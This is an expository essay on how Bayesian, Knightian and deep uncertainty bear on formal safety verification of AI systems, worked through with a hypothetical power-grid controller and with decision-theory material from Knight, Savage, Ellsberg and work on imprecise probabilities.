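# Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty in AI safety verification

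## Risk, uncertainty and the parts of a safety guarantee

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written requirement. Engineers use it for computer chips and aircraft controllers, and some AI researchers want to extend it to AI systems that could do serious damage. Such a proof depends on a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. If the world model is wrong, the system can still do harm even if the proof is valid. The people who build a world model never know everything about the surroundings, so they have to choose how to represent what they don't know, and that choice may determine whether the system passes.

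An AI controller that runs a regional electricity grid might have to keep the risk of a blackout below a limit. *Bayesian uncertainty* is ignorance that a person represents by one probability distribution, which they update by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. It suits the grid's transformers well, because the controller's makers have long records of transformer failures. *Knightian uncertainty*, also called ambiguity, is ignorance for which there is no good basis for choosing one distribution. Customers' reaction to a new tariff that makes power expensive on winter evenings looks like a case of it, because the makers have no records of such reactions, though they can defend a range of estimates. A blackout may also have a cause that is missing from the model because nobody on the project has thought of it. Such a cause is an *unknown unknown*.

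### Knight's three kinds of probability

Knightian uncertainty is named after the American economist Frank Knight, who wanted to explain why firms make a profit when competition should push prices down to costs. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) attributed profit to a kind of ignorance that firms cannot insure against. To isolate it, he classified probabilities by their source.

The six faces of a perfect die are alike, so we know without throwing it that each has a one in six chance of landing up. Knight called this *a priori* probability. An insurer can't work out from first principles how many buildings in a region will burn down, so it counts past fires, which gives a *statistical* probability. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory does some calculations and forms an opinion about how the expansion will turn out, and probably also about how far to trust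 that opinion. Knight called this an *estimate*, and he used "true uncertainty" only for the ignorance behind it.

Knight's distinction depends on whether similar cases can be grouped. A champagne maker cannot tell which bottles will burst, but a nearly constant share of them do, so the loss becomes a fixed cost like labour or materials. Fire insurance does the same by pooling losses across many owners. A decision to expand a factory belongs to no large class of similar cases in which good and bad luck could cancel out. Knight called the measurable kind "risk" and the unmeasurable kind "uncertainty", and wrote that with uncertainty it is generally impossible to form such a group because the situation is "in a high degree unique".

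Knight's boundary between risk and uncertainty is less sharp than later summaries tend to suggest. Insurers never get perfectly uniform groups, and hardly any decision is completely unprecedented, so he allowed for every gradation in between. Even relying on a good statistical record involves judging that whatever made past cases differ from one another will keep operating in the same haphazard way.

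Knight also accepted that people put numbers on true uncertainty all the time, and denied only that those numbers measure an objective chance. He thought that for someone facing a single isolated decision, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. Dent, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *The use of multiple models within an organisation*, warn against citing him as an authority for banning probability from "unmeasurable" cases. They note his particular interest in what insurance can pool, and the century of work on probability since he wrote. Their reading of the book seems right, and it means that identifying a case of true uncertainty does not settle how a world model should represent it.

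### Weights, lists and gaps in the list

An urn helps to separate some cases that people often confuse. Knight imagined two men, one who knows only that the urn holds red and black balls, and another who knows that there are three red balls to every black one. Both can list the colours that might be drawn. The man who knows the ratio can use it to give red a chance of 75%. The other, if he had to bet, would have to act as though the chances were even, but he has no evidence that they are. If somebody has also dropped in a green ball, both lists are incomplete, and knowing the ratio of red to black doesn't help the second man foresee it.

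A person may have a list of possibilities with a probability for each, a list with no probabilities, or a list with something missing. People blur these cases in everyday talk. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous at a briefing in 2002, and Rueß and Burton (2022) used the remark as the epigraph of their paper *Safe AI*. Rumsfeld contrasted unknown unknowns with "known unknowns", a label that fits both the transformers and the tariff even though only the transformers have usable statistics. Technical writers blur the cases too. Dent and colleagues describe Knightian uncertainty as a zone where people may not know what they don't know and where catastrophes occur with unknown probabilities, which puts missing possibilities and missing probabilities under one name. Knight himself kept them apart, at least in passing. After listing the ways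 people differ in handling uncertainty, he added a separate item for occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgement.

Someone checking a safety claim can compute the chance of failure if they have probabilities, or check every entry and report the worst if they have only a list of possibilities without probabilities. Neither method covers a possibility missing from the list, and more caution about the entries already there does not help much. For instance, widening the range of customer responses to the tariff does not account for a cause of blackout unrelated to customers.

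### Aleatoric, epistemic and deep uncertainty

Engineers and statisticians more often distinguish *aleatoric* (or aleatory) uncertainty, which is randomness, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which is lack of knowledge. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model, and aleatoric if not. The label can therefore change when the model does. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, give the example of a die roll. Someone with enough microscopic information about the throw could predict the result, so the roll is random only relative to a coarser model that leaves out those details. They make an exception for events such as radioactive decay, which, according to standard quantum mechanics, would remain random under any richer model.

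In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) stress that the two kinds of uncertainty often coexist and interact. They give the example of wind loads on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its long-term statistics from historical data, so their description of the randomness is also uncertain and improves as data accumulate.

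A standard identity, the law of total variance, splits the spread of a prediction into the two parts. Write Y for the outcome and θ for the unknown parameter of the model. Then, given the data so far,

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | θ)] + Var(E[Y | θ]).

The first term on the right is aleatoric, the average spread that would remain if one knew θ. The second is epistemic, the extra spread that comes from not knowing θ. Suppose a type of transformer fails in a given winter with probability θ, and the engineers consider θ = 0.01 and θ = 0.03 equally likely. For a single transformer (Y = 1 if it fails, 0 if not), the aleatoric part is 0.0195 and the epistemic part is only 0.0001. Now let Y be the number of failures among 1,000 such transformers, which fail independently once θ is fixed. The aleatoric part grows to 19.5 and the epistemic part to 100. Chance variation partly cancels out across the fleet, as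 in Knight's champagne cellar, but an error in the estimated failure rate affects every transformer.

For a single event, the distinction may hardly matter. Dent and colleagues give the example of one toss of a coin that may or may not be fair, where both kinds of uncertainty combine into uncertainty about that toss. Similarly, the engineers can average over θ and give one transformer a failure probability of 0.02.

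The aleatoric/epistemic split differs from Knight's distinction. It classifies uncertainty by whether further knowledge could reduce it, while Knight's classifies it by whether there is a sound basis for a number now. Ignorance about the transformers' failure rate is epistemic, and the records still support a probability distribution over it. Ignorance about the new tariff is also epistemic, because a few winters of data would reduce it, but nothing comparable yet supports a distribution. An author who uses "epistemic" as a synonym for "Knightian" could therefore mean either.

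*Deep uncertainty*, a term from policy analysis, is broader than Knightian uncertainty. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research organisation RAND, defines it as a situation where experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on at least one of three things: the conceptual model of the system, the probability distributions for its key variables, or how to value the outcomes. Knight's concept covers unknown probabilities but not disputes about value, which also arise on real power grids. For example, a regulator, a hospital and a factory owner may never agree on whether a planned one-hour disconnection of a district counts as a blackout. Dent and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for epistemic uncertainty where there is little prospect of consensus on the numbers. They exclude cases where people agree on the broad picture and differ only over detail,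 since an analyst can handle those by varying the inputs and seeing whether the answer changes.

Deep uncertainty can exist without unknown unknowns. *Managing deep uncertainty* describes it as a situation in which the parties can list possible models, futures and outcomes but cannot rank them by likelihood or importance. RAND's wording, under which people may not know the right model, leaves more room for possibilities that nobody has listed.

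### The parts of a guaranteed safe AI system

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell (2024), generalised the idea of a safety proof for AI. It first describes a limit of testing. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, one may conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles, as long as conditions stay the same. But human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them. In Knight's terms, the miles already driven and the miles to come would then no longer form one group. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that stronger guarantees will need an explicit model of the world, and they ask for three components.

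The *world model* describes what happens when the system acts. It can be a single model, a set of models or a probability distribution over models, and it only needs to cover enough of the world to express the safety requirement. Types of world model have also been ranked by how much safety they would provide. The *safety specification* states precisely which effects are acceptable, often as a limit on the probability of harm. Ideally, it reflects risk criteria that society has agreed on through collective deliberation. The *verifier* is a procedure that checks whether the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. Its output might be a formal proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on such a bound as computing time grows.

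Some safety claims can be checked without a world model. "For every meter reading in this range, the controller never orders more than 400 megawatts through this line" is a claim about inputs and outputs, so a verifier can in principle check it by examining the controller alone. But whether the controller causes a blackout also depends on transformers, weather and customers, and examining its code cannot provide facts about those.

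Harm is harder still, because it involves a comparison with things that did not happen. In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues define it using a causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on others. Each outcome gets a utility between 0 and 1, and the context determines a default utility that counts as normal. An action causes harm if it brings about an outcome worse than the default and some alternative action would have brought about a better one. Suppose the controller cuts off a district's power for an hour. Under this definition, the cut was harmful if bringing a reserve power station online would have kept everyone supplied, but not if every alternative would have ended at least as badly. Working out what the alternatives would have led to requires a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues treat the definition as a starting point and acknowledge that applying it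 in a complex world model would be a challenge.

The formal version of the proposal shows where ignorance enters. Let S be the possible states of the world, A the actions and O the observations. A policy π, which is the controller's rule for choosing actions, assigns a distribution over actions to each history of observations and past actions. A world model m is a function

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)),

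where Δ stands for probability distributions and P for sets. For each state and action, then, the model returns a *set* of probability distributions over what the system will observe and which state comes next. A set with one member is ordinary probability. A larger set (a credal set, for example) can represent Knightian uncertainty. The specification ψ assigns to each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, the verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permissible range.

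The notation can express both kinds of uncertainty, and Dalrymple and colleagues call a satisfactory way of handling both "a key challenge" for world models. They are most specific about human behaviour, which they doubt anyone could model both interpretably and very accurately. They note that such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. They suggest using *nondeterminism*, where a model allows several possibilities without assigning them probabilities. The model gives a set of ways each person might behave, and the verifier has to check that the specification holds for all of them.

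The notation is less useful for handling unknown unknowns. The definition does require the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification, overestimating them where feasible. This is a reasonable standard to aim for, but a verifier that works inside a model cannot confirm that the model is complete.

### The grid controller in numbers

Dalrymple and colleagues list power grids among the critical infrastructure their approach might help secure. In a hypothetical example, the controller sets the evening tariff, calls on reserve power stations and can disconnect districts as a last resort. The specification allows a probability of at most 0.006 of an uncontrolled blackout in the region in a given winter.

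In the model, a blackout happens only if the main transformer fails at a peak hour and customers respond so weakly to the tariff that demand exceeds what the rest of the grid can carry. Based on the records, the probability of such a transformer failure is 0.02 per winter. No utility has tried this tariff, so the engineers can say only that, if the transformer fails, the probability of too weak a response is between 0.1 and 0.4. The probability of a blackout per winter is therefore between 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 and 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008.

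Two engineers can agree on every fact about the grid and still disagree about whether the controller passes. One spreads belief evenly over the range, gets an average of 0.25 for the customers and 0.005 for the blackout, and passes it. The other refuses to weight the range, takes its worst point, gets 0.008, and fails it.

Neither figure accounts for causes missing from the model. For example, a faulty software update could set thousands of household batteries charging at once on a grid whose model has no variable for batteries. Better transformer records or a narrower range for the tariff would not bring that event into the calculation.

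## The case for a single probability distribution, and Ellsberg's challenge

The engineer who passed the grid controller averaged a range of estimates about customers and treated the result like any other probability. Strict Bayesians think a rational person handles every kind of ignorance this way, which would leave Knightian uncertainty with no special role. They have two main arguments, one about betting and one about choice in general. Anyone who agrees with the engineer who failed the controller has to reject at least one premise of each argument.

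### The Dutch book argument

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey remarked in passing that people whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability are vulnerable to a Dutch book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, there is still confusion about what he meant to show. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed the idea by treating probabilities as prices.

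In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone has 51% confidence in a claim and 51% confidence in its opposite. They would pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true, and the same for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. Exactly one ticket will pay, so they spend $1.02 to get $1. Someone with 40% confidence in each would sell both tickets for a total of 80 cents and then owe $1. De Finetti showed that people are safe from such guaranteed losses only if their prices obey the laws of probability.

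The argument has four premises:

1. If your confidence in an event is p, then p dollars is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens.
2. You should be willing either to buy or to sell the ticket at that price.
3. The fair price of a bundle of tickets is the sum of their separate prices.
4. It is irrational to accept prices that guarantee a loss.

Critics have mostly attacked the demand for a single price at which a person would both buy and sell. Zappia (2021), in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, recounts how the statistician Cedric Smith dropped this demand in 1961 and showed that a person can do so without becoming exploitable. The cautious engineer, for example, puts the chance of too weak a response to the tariff between 0.1 and 0.4, with all bets called off unless the transformer fails. This engineer might pay up to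 10 cents for a ticket on a weak response but sell one only for 40 cents or more. For a ticket on an adequate response, the two prices would be 60 and 90 cents. Buying both tickets costs 70 cents and returns $1, while selling both brings in $1.30 and costs $1, so a bookmaker cannot exploit the gap between the engineer's buying and selling prices.

Bayesians reply that people can't avoid betting. In the blog series *Knightian Uncertainty*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2014) distinguishes the bets that con artists offer, which one should usually refuse, from the bets implicit in every decision. Doing nothing is also a choice, and on the grid, leaving the controller switched off carries its own risk of a blackout. But this doesn't restore the missing premise, because the cautious engineer's one forced choice to reject the controller doesn't reveal a price at which the engineer would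 take either side of a bet.

The premise about bundles, which *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) calls the Package Principle, is also open to question. In one of Soares's examples, a man thinks the chance that a coin landed heads is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. He is offered two tickets at 50 cents each, one paying $1.10 on heads and the other $1.10 on tails. He judges each ticket by the worst chance in his range, which makes it worth only 44 cents, so he refuses either one alone. But he buys the pair, which costs $1 and is certain to return $1.10. No single probability of heads fits these choices, because it would make at least one ticket worth 55 cents or more. Soares concedes that values need not add up in general, since two potions might each make you ill but together give you superpowers. The Bayesian can still say that small sums of money do not interact like potions,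 and that anyone who refuses each ticket alone needs some other explanation for doing so.

Hardly anyone defends accepting a guaranteed loss, but avoiding one takes only consistent betting. Binmore (2017) points out in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that consistency does not imply accuracy. A roulette player who feels lucky can bet consistently, and so could an engineer who, on no evidence, put the chance of a weak customer response at one in a million. *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* finds more value in the Dutch book argument than most of the argument's critics do, but even it does not try to show that everybody must accept the conclusion.

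### Savage's theorem

The American statistician Leonard Savage started from preferences instead of prices. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he described a decision in terms of *states*, the ways the world might be, and *acts*, the available options. Each act leads to some consequence in each state. Savage set out axioms for a rational person's preferences among acts, and most of the dispute is about two of them.

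*Completeness* requires that, of any two acts, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Savage combined this with transitivity, which requires that someone who prefers a first act to a second and the second to a third also prefers the first to the third. The *sure-thing principle* requires that, if two acts have the same consequence in some of the states, the choice between them does not depend on what that consequence is.

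The remaining axioms are less controversial here. One, for example, requires that the event on which you would rather stake a prize should not change with the size of the prize. Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy all the axioms, there is a single probability distribution p and a utility function u such that the person prefers act f to act g exactly when

E_p[u(f)] > E_p[u(g)].

The theorem derives probabilities from the person's choices without assuming that the person has any in mind, so anyone who accepts the axioms behaves as if they had one distribution over all the states.

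One objection to completeness is that people sometimes cannot rank two options. Suppose the grid's owners can't decide between the tariff controller and a conventional one. If they were indifferent, a small discount on either should settle the matter. If it doesn't, they seem to have no ranking at all. Soares's point about inaction applies again, since the owners will end up running something. However, their choice may depend on who spoke last at the meeting, which would make it weak evidence of a settled preference. Savage himself was uneasy about this. He noted that we feel surer of some probability judgements than of others, and complained that neither his theory nor any other device he knew made that difference less vague.

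The sure-thing principle has a more persuasive rationale. Suppose two acts, f and g, give the same outcome in some states, and you would choose f over g if you learned that none of those states had occurred. If you learned that one of them had occurred, you wouldn't care which act you had chosen. So there seems to be no reason to choose g before you find out. Savage thought that no other principle of decision found "such ready acceptance", except for those of logic and possibly completeness and transitivity.

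### The three-colour urn

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described situations in which many reasonable people violate Savage's axioms and do not want to correct themselves. In the best-known example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in a proportion you don't know. Someone will draw one ball at random, and you choose between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV.

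| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People very often prefer bet I to bet II and bet IV to bet III. Bet I has a known 1/3 chance of winning, and bet IV has a known 2/3 chance. The chance of winning bet II could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the chance of winning bet III could be anything from 1/3 to 1.

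No single distribution produces both preferences. Let r, b and y be the probabilities of red, black and yellow, and let $100 have utility 1 and $0 utility 0. The expected utilities of the four bets are then r, b, r + y and b + y. Preferring I to II requires

r > b,

and preferring IV to III requires

b + y > r + y, which means b > r.

Choosing different utilities doesn't reconcile the two preferences with a single probability distribution as long as $100 is better than nothing, because it only multiplies both sides of each comparison by the same positive number. The two preferences also violate the sure-thing principle. Within each pair, both bets pay the same on yellow. The second pair differs from the first only in that this shared payment is $100 instead of $0, which shouldn't change the preference but does.

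Ellsberg's evidence was anecdotal, since he had questioned colleagues informally, but those colleagues were unusually well informed. The economist Paul Samuelson and some others kept to the axioms. Others broke them cheerfully. Savage was among those who still wanted to break the axioms after reflection, and some in this group were dismayed because they had been committed to them.

Ellsberg argued that people consider not only payoffs and likelihoods but also how good their information about the likelihoods is. He called the poor quality of that information *ambiguity*. He proposed a rule that gives some weight to a bet's expected value on the person's best estimate and the rest to its worst expected value among the distributions that seem reasonable. Suppose a win is worth 6, the best estimate is a third for each colour, and that estimate gets a quarter of the weight. Bets I to IV then score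 2, 0.5, 2.5 and 4, which matches the common pattern of preferring I to II and IV to III. If a sample from the urn increased confidence in the best estimate and raised its weight to three quarters, the scores would be 2, 1.5, 3.5 and 4. The preferences would stay the same, but the gap within each pair would shrink from 1.5 to 0.5.

The same choice can arise on the grid. Suppose one controller has a blackout risk of 0.005 per winter, according to long records, and the tariff controller's risk is somewhere between 0.002 and 0.008. A Bayesian who spreads belief evenly over that range gets an average of 0.005, and so considers the two equally safe for the coming winter. Most of Ellsberg's colleagues would presumably have preferred the controller with the records.

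### The Bayesian replies

One reply is that the common pattern of choices is a mistake. The statistician Howard Raiffa reported in 1961 that people who at first violated the axioms changed their choices to fit them when he presented the problem differently, and he concluded that they needed teaching. According to Zappia, Ellsberg answered that Raiffa's versions suppressed significant information. When Savage gave inconsistent answers to an earlier puzzle from the French economist Maurice Allais, he called them an error and corrected them. Zappia found no such retraction about Ellsberg's urn in Savage's published work or surviving letters. Savage told de Finetti there might be "a grain of truth" in what Ellsberg was trying to say. In 1963 he wrote to the economist William Fellner that he hoped he would recognise a better system if one came along, but he was still waiting for critics to supply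 the mathematics.

It is hard to call the pattern a mistake without assuming that the axioms bind us, which is the point in dispute. Shafer (1986) goes further in *Savage Revisited*, arguing that Savage's case for the axioms as norms itself relies on assumptions that experiments have refuted. But adding a coin toss strengthens the case for calling the pattern a mistake. Suppose you commit to betting on black if a fair coin lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. Whatever the mix in the urn, your chance of winning is exactly 1/3, the same as for red. Once the coin has landed, though, you hold an ambiguous bet on one colour, and if you dislike ambiguity you would pay a little to swap it for a bet on red. Whichever way the coin lands, you would pay for the 1/3 chance you already had before the toss. You could avoid this by making a plan before the toss and keeping to it. I find this the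 most damaging argument against applying a dislike of ambiguity one step at a time.

 The grid offers no equivalent of the coin, however, because no available act gains from a weak customer response.

Another reply is that someone unsure of a probability can average over its possible values to get a single probability. If the urn holds k black balls, the chance of drawing black is k/90. Someone with no reason to favour black over yellow will expect 30 black balls on average, so their probability of black is 1/3. The Bayesian says nothing else about the mix matters for a single draw. Ellsberg accepted that people can form such an average, and imagined a Bayesian accusing the cautious person of counting the worst cases twice, since the average already includes them. The cautious person answers that they would back the estimate "if we were betting with pennies", but that it rests on very little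 information.

Averaging also requires weights, and an engineer who doesn't know which chance is right has no basis for choosing them. The tariff controller passes if the average chance of a weak response is at most 0.3. Even weights on 0.1 and 0.4 give 0.25, so it passes. An engineer who put three quarters of the weight on 0.4 would get 0.325, hence a blackout risk of 0.0065, and would fail it. The philosopher John Norton objects that a single distribution cannot distinguish neutral evidence from evidence against a claim. If someone knows nothing about a hundred rival explanations and gives each 1%, their probability for any one of them looks the same as that of someone with strong evidence against it. *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much* (Benétreau-Dupin, 2014) takes up this objection and proposes using a family of distributions instead.

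Bayesians can reproduce some of the caution without leaving their framework. *A Bayesian model of Knightian uncertainty* (2015) represents uncertainty as a belief about the parameter that governs a person's future income. Whether this uncertainty reduces to ordinary risk depends on how well the person can even out spending between good and bad years. The resulting precautions may look excessive to an outsider.

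Suspicion can also produce Ellsberg's pattern. Soares describes a Bayesian who believes that nature sees the bet and then always fills the urn in the worst way for the bettor. This person picks I and IV while maximising expected utility. The inequalities do not rule that out, because they assume the same urn for both choices. Binmore reports that many studies have confirmed Ellsberg's pattern, but that he and his colleagues found very little aversion to ambiguity when the experimenter had little room to rig the draw. Suspicion may therefore explain much of how people bet on urns. It is a poor reason for caution about the tariff unless customers would respond more weakly because the controller was relying on them.

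Soares argues against maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst-case expected value. He objects that someone who follows it treats one part of their uncertainty defensively and gambles freely on the rest. In one of his examples, the rule favours a bet that loses $1,000 99% of the time over one that wins a few dollars, because the known odds give the first bet a slightly higher average payoff in the worse of two boxes. He thinks people should express caution through their utilities, by assigning a very low utility to a ruinous loss and then maximising expected utility as usual. He accepts that worst-case thinking may still help real people, who tend to be overconfident.

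This advice is hard to apply to a safety specification that limits a probability. The tariff controller's average risk remains 0.005 however bad a blackout is. Regulators could demand more caution by lowering the limit from 0.006 to 0.004, but then the controller whose risk of 0.005 comes from long records would fail too. With only a single number for each controller, they cannot be stricter about just the poorly understood one.

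A later LessWrong discussion, *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, partly accepts Soares's criticism, agreeing that the term "Knightian uncertainty" wrongly suggests that nobody can reduce the uncertainty. It keeps the term anyway, because the term describes much of what stops people who reason in explicit probabilities from communicating with others about AI.

### Small worlds

Savage intended his theory only for what he called a *small world*, where a person can think through every relevant possibility in advance. In a passage that his son quotes in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), he compared the theory to the proverb "Look before you leap" and contrasted it with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Binmore notes that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside small worlds.

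The restriction follows from Savage's view of where probabilities come from. On Binmore's reading, you ask yourself what you would believe after each possible course of events. Your first answers will probably contradict one another, so you adjust them, trusting some more than others, until they are consistent. A single prior distribution then follows from the consistent answers, and Bayes' rule merely saves you from remembering them all. Many modern Bayesians instead start with a prior and derive the later beliefs from it, which leaves open where the prior came from.

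One transformer and one tariff over one winter might be a small enough world for this exercise. The real grid also has household devices, software suppliers and customers who adapt to the controller. Suppose that halfway through the winter the engineers learn of the surge in battery charging that their model left out. Bayes' rule only shifts probability among the states they had listed, but they may also want to revise their earlier beliefs about how customers respond to the tariff. That revision would be irrational in Savage's small world, because they should have considered the batteries beforehand, but Binmore argues that in a large world they would be foolish not to reconsider.

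Binmore does not object to Bayesian statistics where similar priors have worked well in similar cases, and the transformer records are such a case. The urn is not a large world either, because the list of colours is complete, so Ellsberg's challenge is separate from Binmore's.

Binmore proposes using the old probabilities to bound the probabilities of new events after a surprise like the batteries. A new event's lower probability is the probability of the largest old event it contains, and its upper probability is the probability of the smallest old event that contains it. One new event is that the transformer fails at a peak hour and the batteries also surge. It contains no old event except the impossible one, so its lower probability is 0. It lies inside the old event that the transformer fails, so its upper probability is 0.02, more than three times the limit for a blackout. The engineers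 can calculate this range only after somebody has thought of the batteries.

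## Sets of probabilities and rules for deciding with them

Much of the mathematics that Savage was waiting for now exists. It replaces the single probability distribution with a *credal set*, a closed convex set of distributions. "Convex" means that the set contains every weighted average of its members, and "closed" means that it includes its boundary. The tariff controller's credal set has one distribution for each probability from 0.1 to 0.4 of a weak customer response.

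The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley did much to develop the approach. Both thought imprecise beliefs can be the right response to thin evidence, and not just a result of limited time or brainpower. Walley considered lack of information the most important source of imprecision. Elga (2010) quotes him in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* before arguing against him. On Walley's and Levi's view, an engineer with unlimited computing power and the same data on the tariff would still be wrong to settle on one number.

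### Lower and upper expectation

For a credal set C and a quantity X, the lower and upper expectations are the smallest and largest expected values that any distribution in the set gives:

E̲[X] = min { E_P[X] : P in C },

Ē[X] = max { E_P[X] : P in C }.

Let X be the number of households that lose power in a winter. Suppose that a transformer failure forces the controller to disconnect 20,000 households if customers respond adequately to the tariff, and that a weak response blacks out all 500,000. The transformer fails with probability 0.02. If q is the chance of a weak response, the expected number is

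0.02 × [20,000(1 − q) + 500,000q].

This is 1,360 households at q = 0.1 and 4,240 at q = 0.4, which are the lower and upper expectations. The values in between do not need to be checked, because expected value is linear in the probabilities and so its extremes always lie at corners of the set.

If X is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, the same formulas give the event's lower and upper probabilities. For a blackout, these are 0.002 and 0.008. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* notes that the upper probability of an event is 1 minus the lower probability of its opposite. A verifier that can compute lower probabilities can therefore compute upper probabilities too.

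According to the encyclopedia, these summaries also leave out part of the belief. Suppose the chance of a weak response is between 0.1 and 0.4 in the north of the region, and always 0.05 higher in the south. The two ranges overlap, so someone who saw only the ranges could not tell that a weak response is more likely in the south, even though this is true under every distribution in the set.

### Maximin and the independence axiom

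In their 1989 paper *Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior*, the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler did for maximin what Savage had done for expected utility. They listed axioms for preferences and proved that anyone who satisfies them behaves as if they had a credal set C and a utility function u, and preferred act f to act g exactly when

min { E_P[u(f)] : P in C } > min { E_P[u(g)] : P in C }.

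Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken the *independence* axiom, which plays a similar role to Savage's sure-thing principle. Independence requires that if you prefer f to g, you also prefer a lottery between f and any third act h to the same lottery with g in place of f. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when h has the same outcome in every state, and call the weaker axiom *certainty-independence*. They add *uncertainty aversion*, which requires that if you are indifferent between two acts, you like a mixture of them at least as much as either.

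Independence is weakened to certainty-independence because mixing can hedge. Suppose f pays 6 if customers respond weakly and g pays 1 if they respond adequately. Each has a worst expected value of 0.6, so maximin ranks them equally. A half-and-half mixture pays 3 on a weak response and 0.5 on an adequate one. Its worst expected value is 0.75, so maximin prefers it, which full independence would rule out. Mixing f and g with the same guaranteed payment provides no hedge and leaves them ranked equally, so certainty-independence still holds.

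### Four rules and one damaged delivery

Maximin is one way to act on a credal set. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) gives an example that distinguishes it from other rules. A robot carrying 1,000 cupcakes to a banquet falls down a flight of stairs that is either ten or fifteen feet high. The shorter fall breaks one cupcake and the longer one breaks ten, which is more than the client will tolerate. The robot can continue, go back for a new batch, or open the box and check before deciding, which reduces the payoff by 4,999 units of utility. The *regret* of an option is how far its payoff falls short of the best payoff available in the same state.

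| Option | Payoff, 1 broken | Payoff, 10 broken | Regret, 1 broken | Regret, 10 broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Check | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 | 4,999 |

A Bayesian who considers the two heights equally likely should check, by a margin of one unit. If either height instead has a probability of 0.51, the best choice is to continue or to go back, depending on which height is more likely. The choice of weights determines the answer, as it did for the tariff controller.

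Now let a passer-by truthfully report that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. That is more likely if only one is broken (probability 0.9) than if ten are (about 0.35). The four rules then give four different answers:

- *Maximin* compares the worst payoffs, which are −10,000, 0 and −4,999. The robot goes back.
- *Minimax regret* compares the largest regrets, which are 10,000, 10,000 and 4,999. The robot checks.
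- *Weighted regret*, which is Halpern and Leung's own rule, first multiplies the regrets under each hypothesis by a weight. The hypothesis that best predicted the evidence has weight 1, and the other gets 0.35/0.9, or about 0.39. The largest weighted regrets are about 3,900 for continuing, 10,000 for going back and 4,999 for checking. The robot continues.
- *E-admissibility*, the core of Levi's rule, allows any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. It allows all three.

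Checking is barely E-admissible, because it is the best option only when the chance of a single broken cupcake is between 0.4999 and 0.5001. If the set left out mixtures of the two hypotheses, checking would not be E-admissible. Adding the mixtures makes no difference to maximin or minimax regret.

Maximin ignores how plausible each hypothesis is, and so does minimax regret unless it is weighted. Weighted regret becomes ordinary expected utility as evidence accumulates and all the weight settles on one hypothesis. The regret rules also satisfy a form of the full independence axiom, which maximin does not. But they have a defect, which is that adding an option the robot doesn't take can change which of the others they select. If the robot gets a fourth option that doubles the stakes of continuing, paying 20,000 or −20,000, the largest regret from checking rises to 14,999. The largest regret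 from continuing stays at 10,000, so minimax regret now selects continuing.

This matters for safety specifications because the definition of harm in Dalrymple and colleagues' appendix also depends on which alternatives were available. If regulators measured harm by regret, a utility company could change its controller's score by adding or removing options. Halpern and Leung's later *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) allows regret to be calculated against a different list of options from the one the agent can choose from. Regulators could therefore fix the comparison list in advance, though they would have to defend what they put on it.

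### When learning widens the range

The usual way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in it. This can have an odd result called *dilation*, where the range of probabilities for an event gets wider whatever one learns. Wheeler's *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability* credits Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman with striking work on it.

Suppose a monitor detects without error whether the main transformer will fail this winter, and lights either a "fault" lamp or a "sound" lamp. An installer may have swapped the lamps, and the engineers can only put the chance of that, s, between 0.1 and 0.9. If the fault lamp lights, the probability of failure is

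0.02(1 − s) / [0.02(1 − s) + 0.98s],

which is about 0.155 at s = 0.1 and 0.002 at s = 0.9. If the sound lamp lights, the range is the same, with the ends reversed. Before looking, the engineers had a precise probability of 0.02. After looking, they have a range from 0.002 to 0.155, whichever lamp is on.

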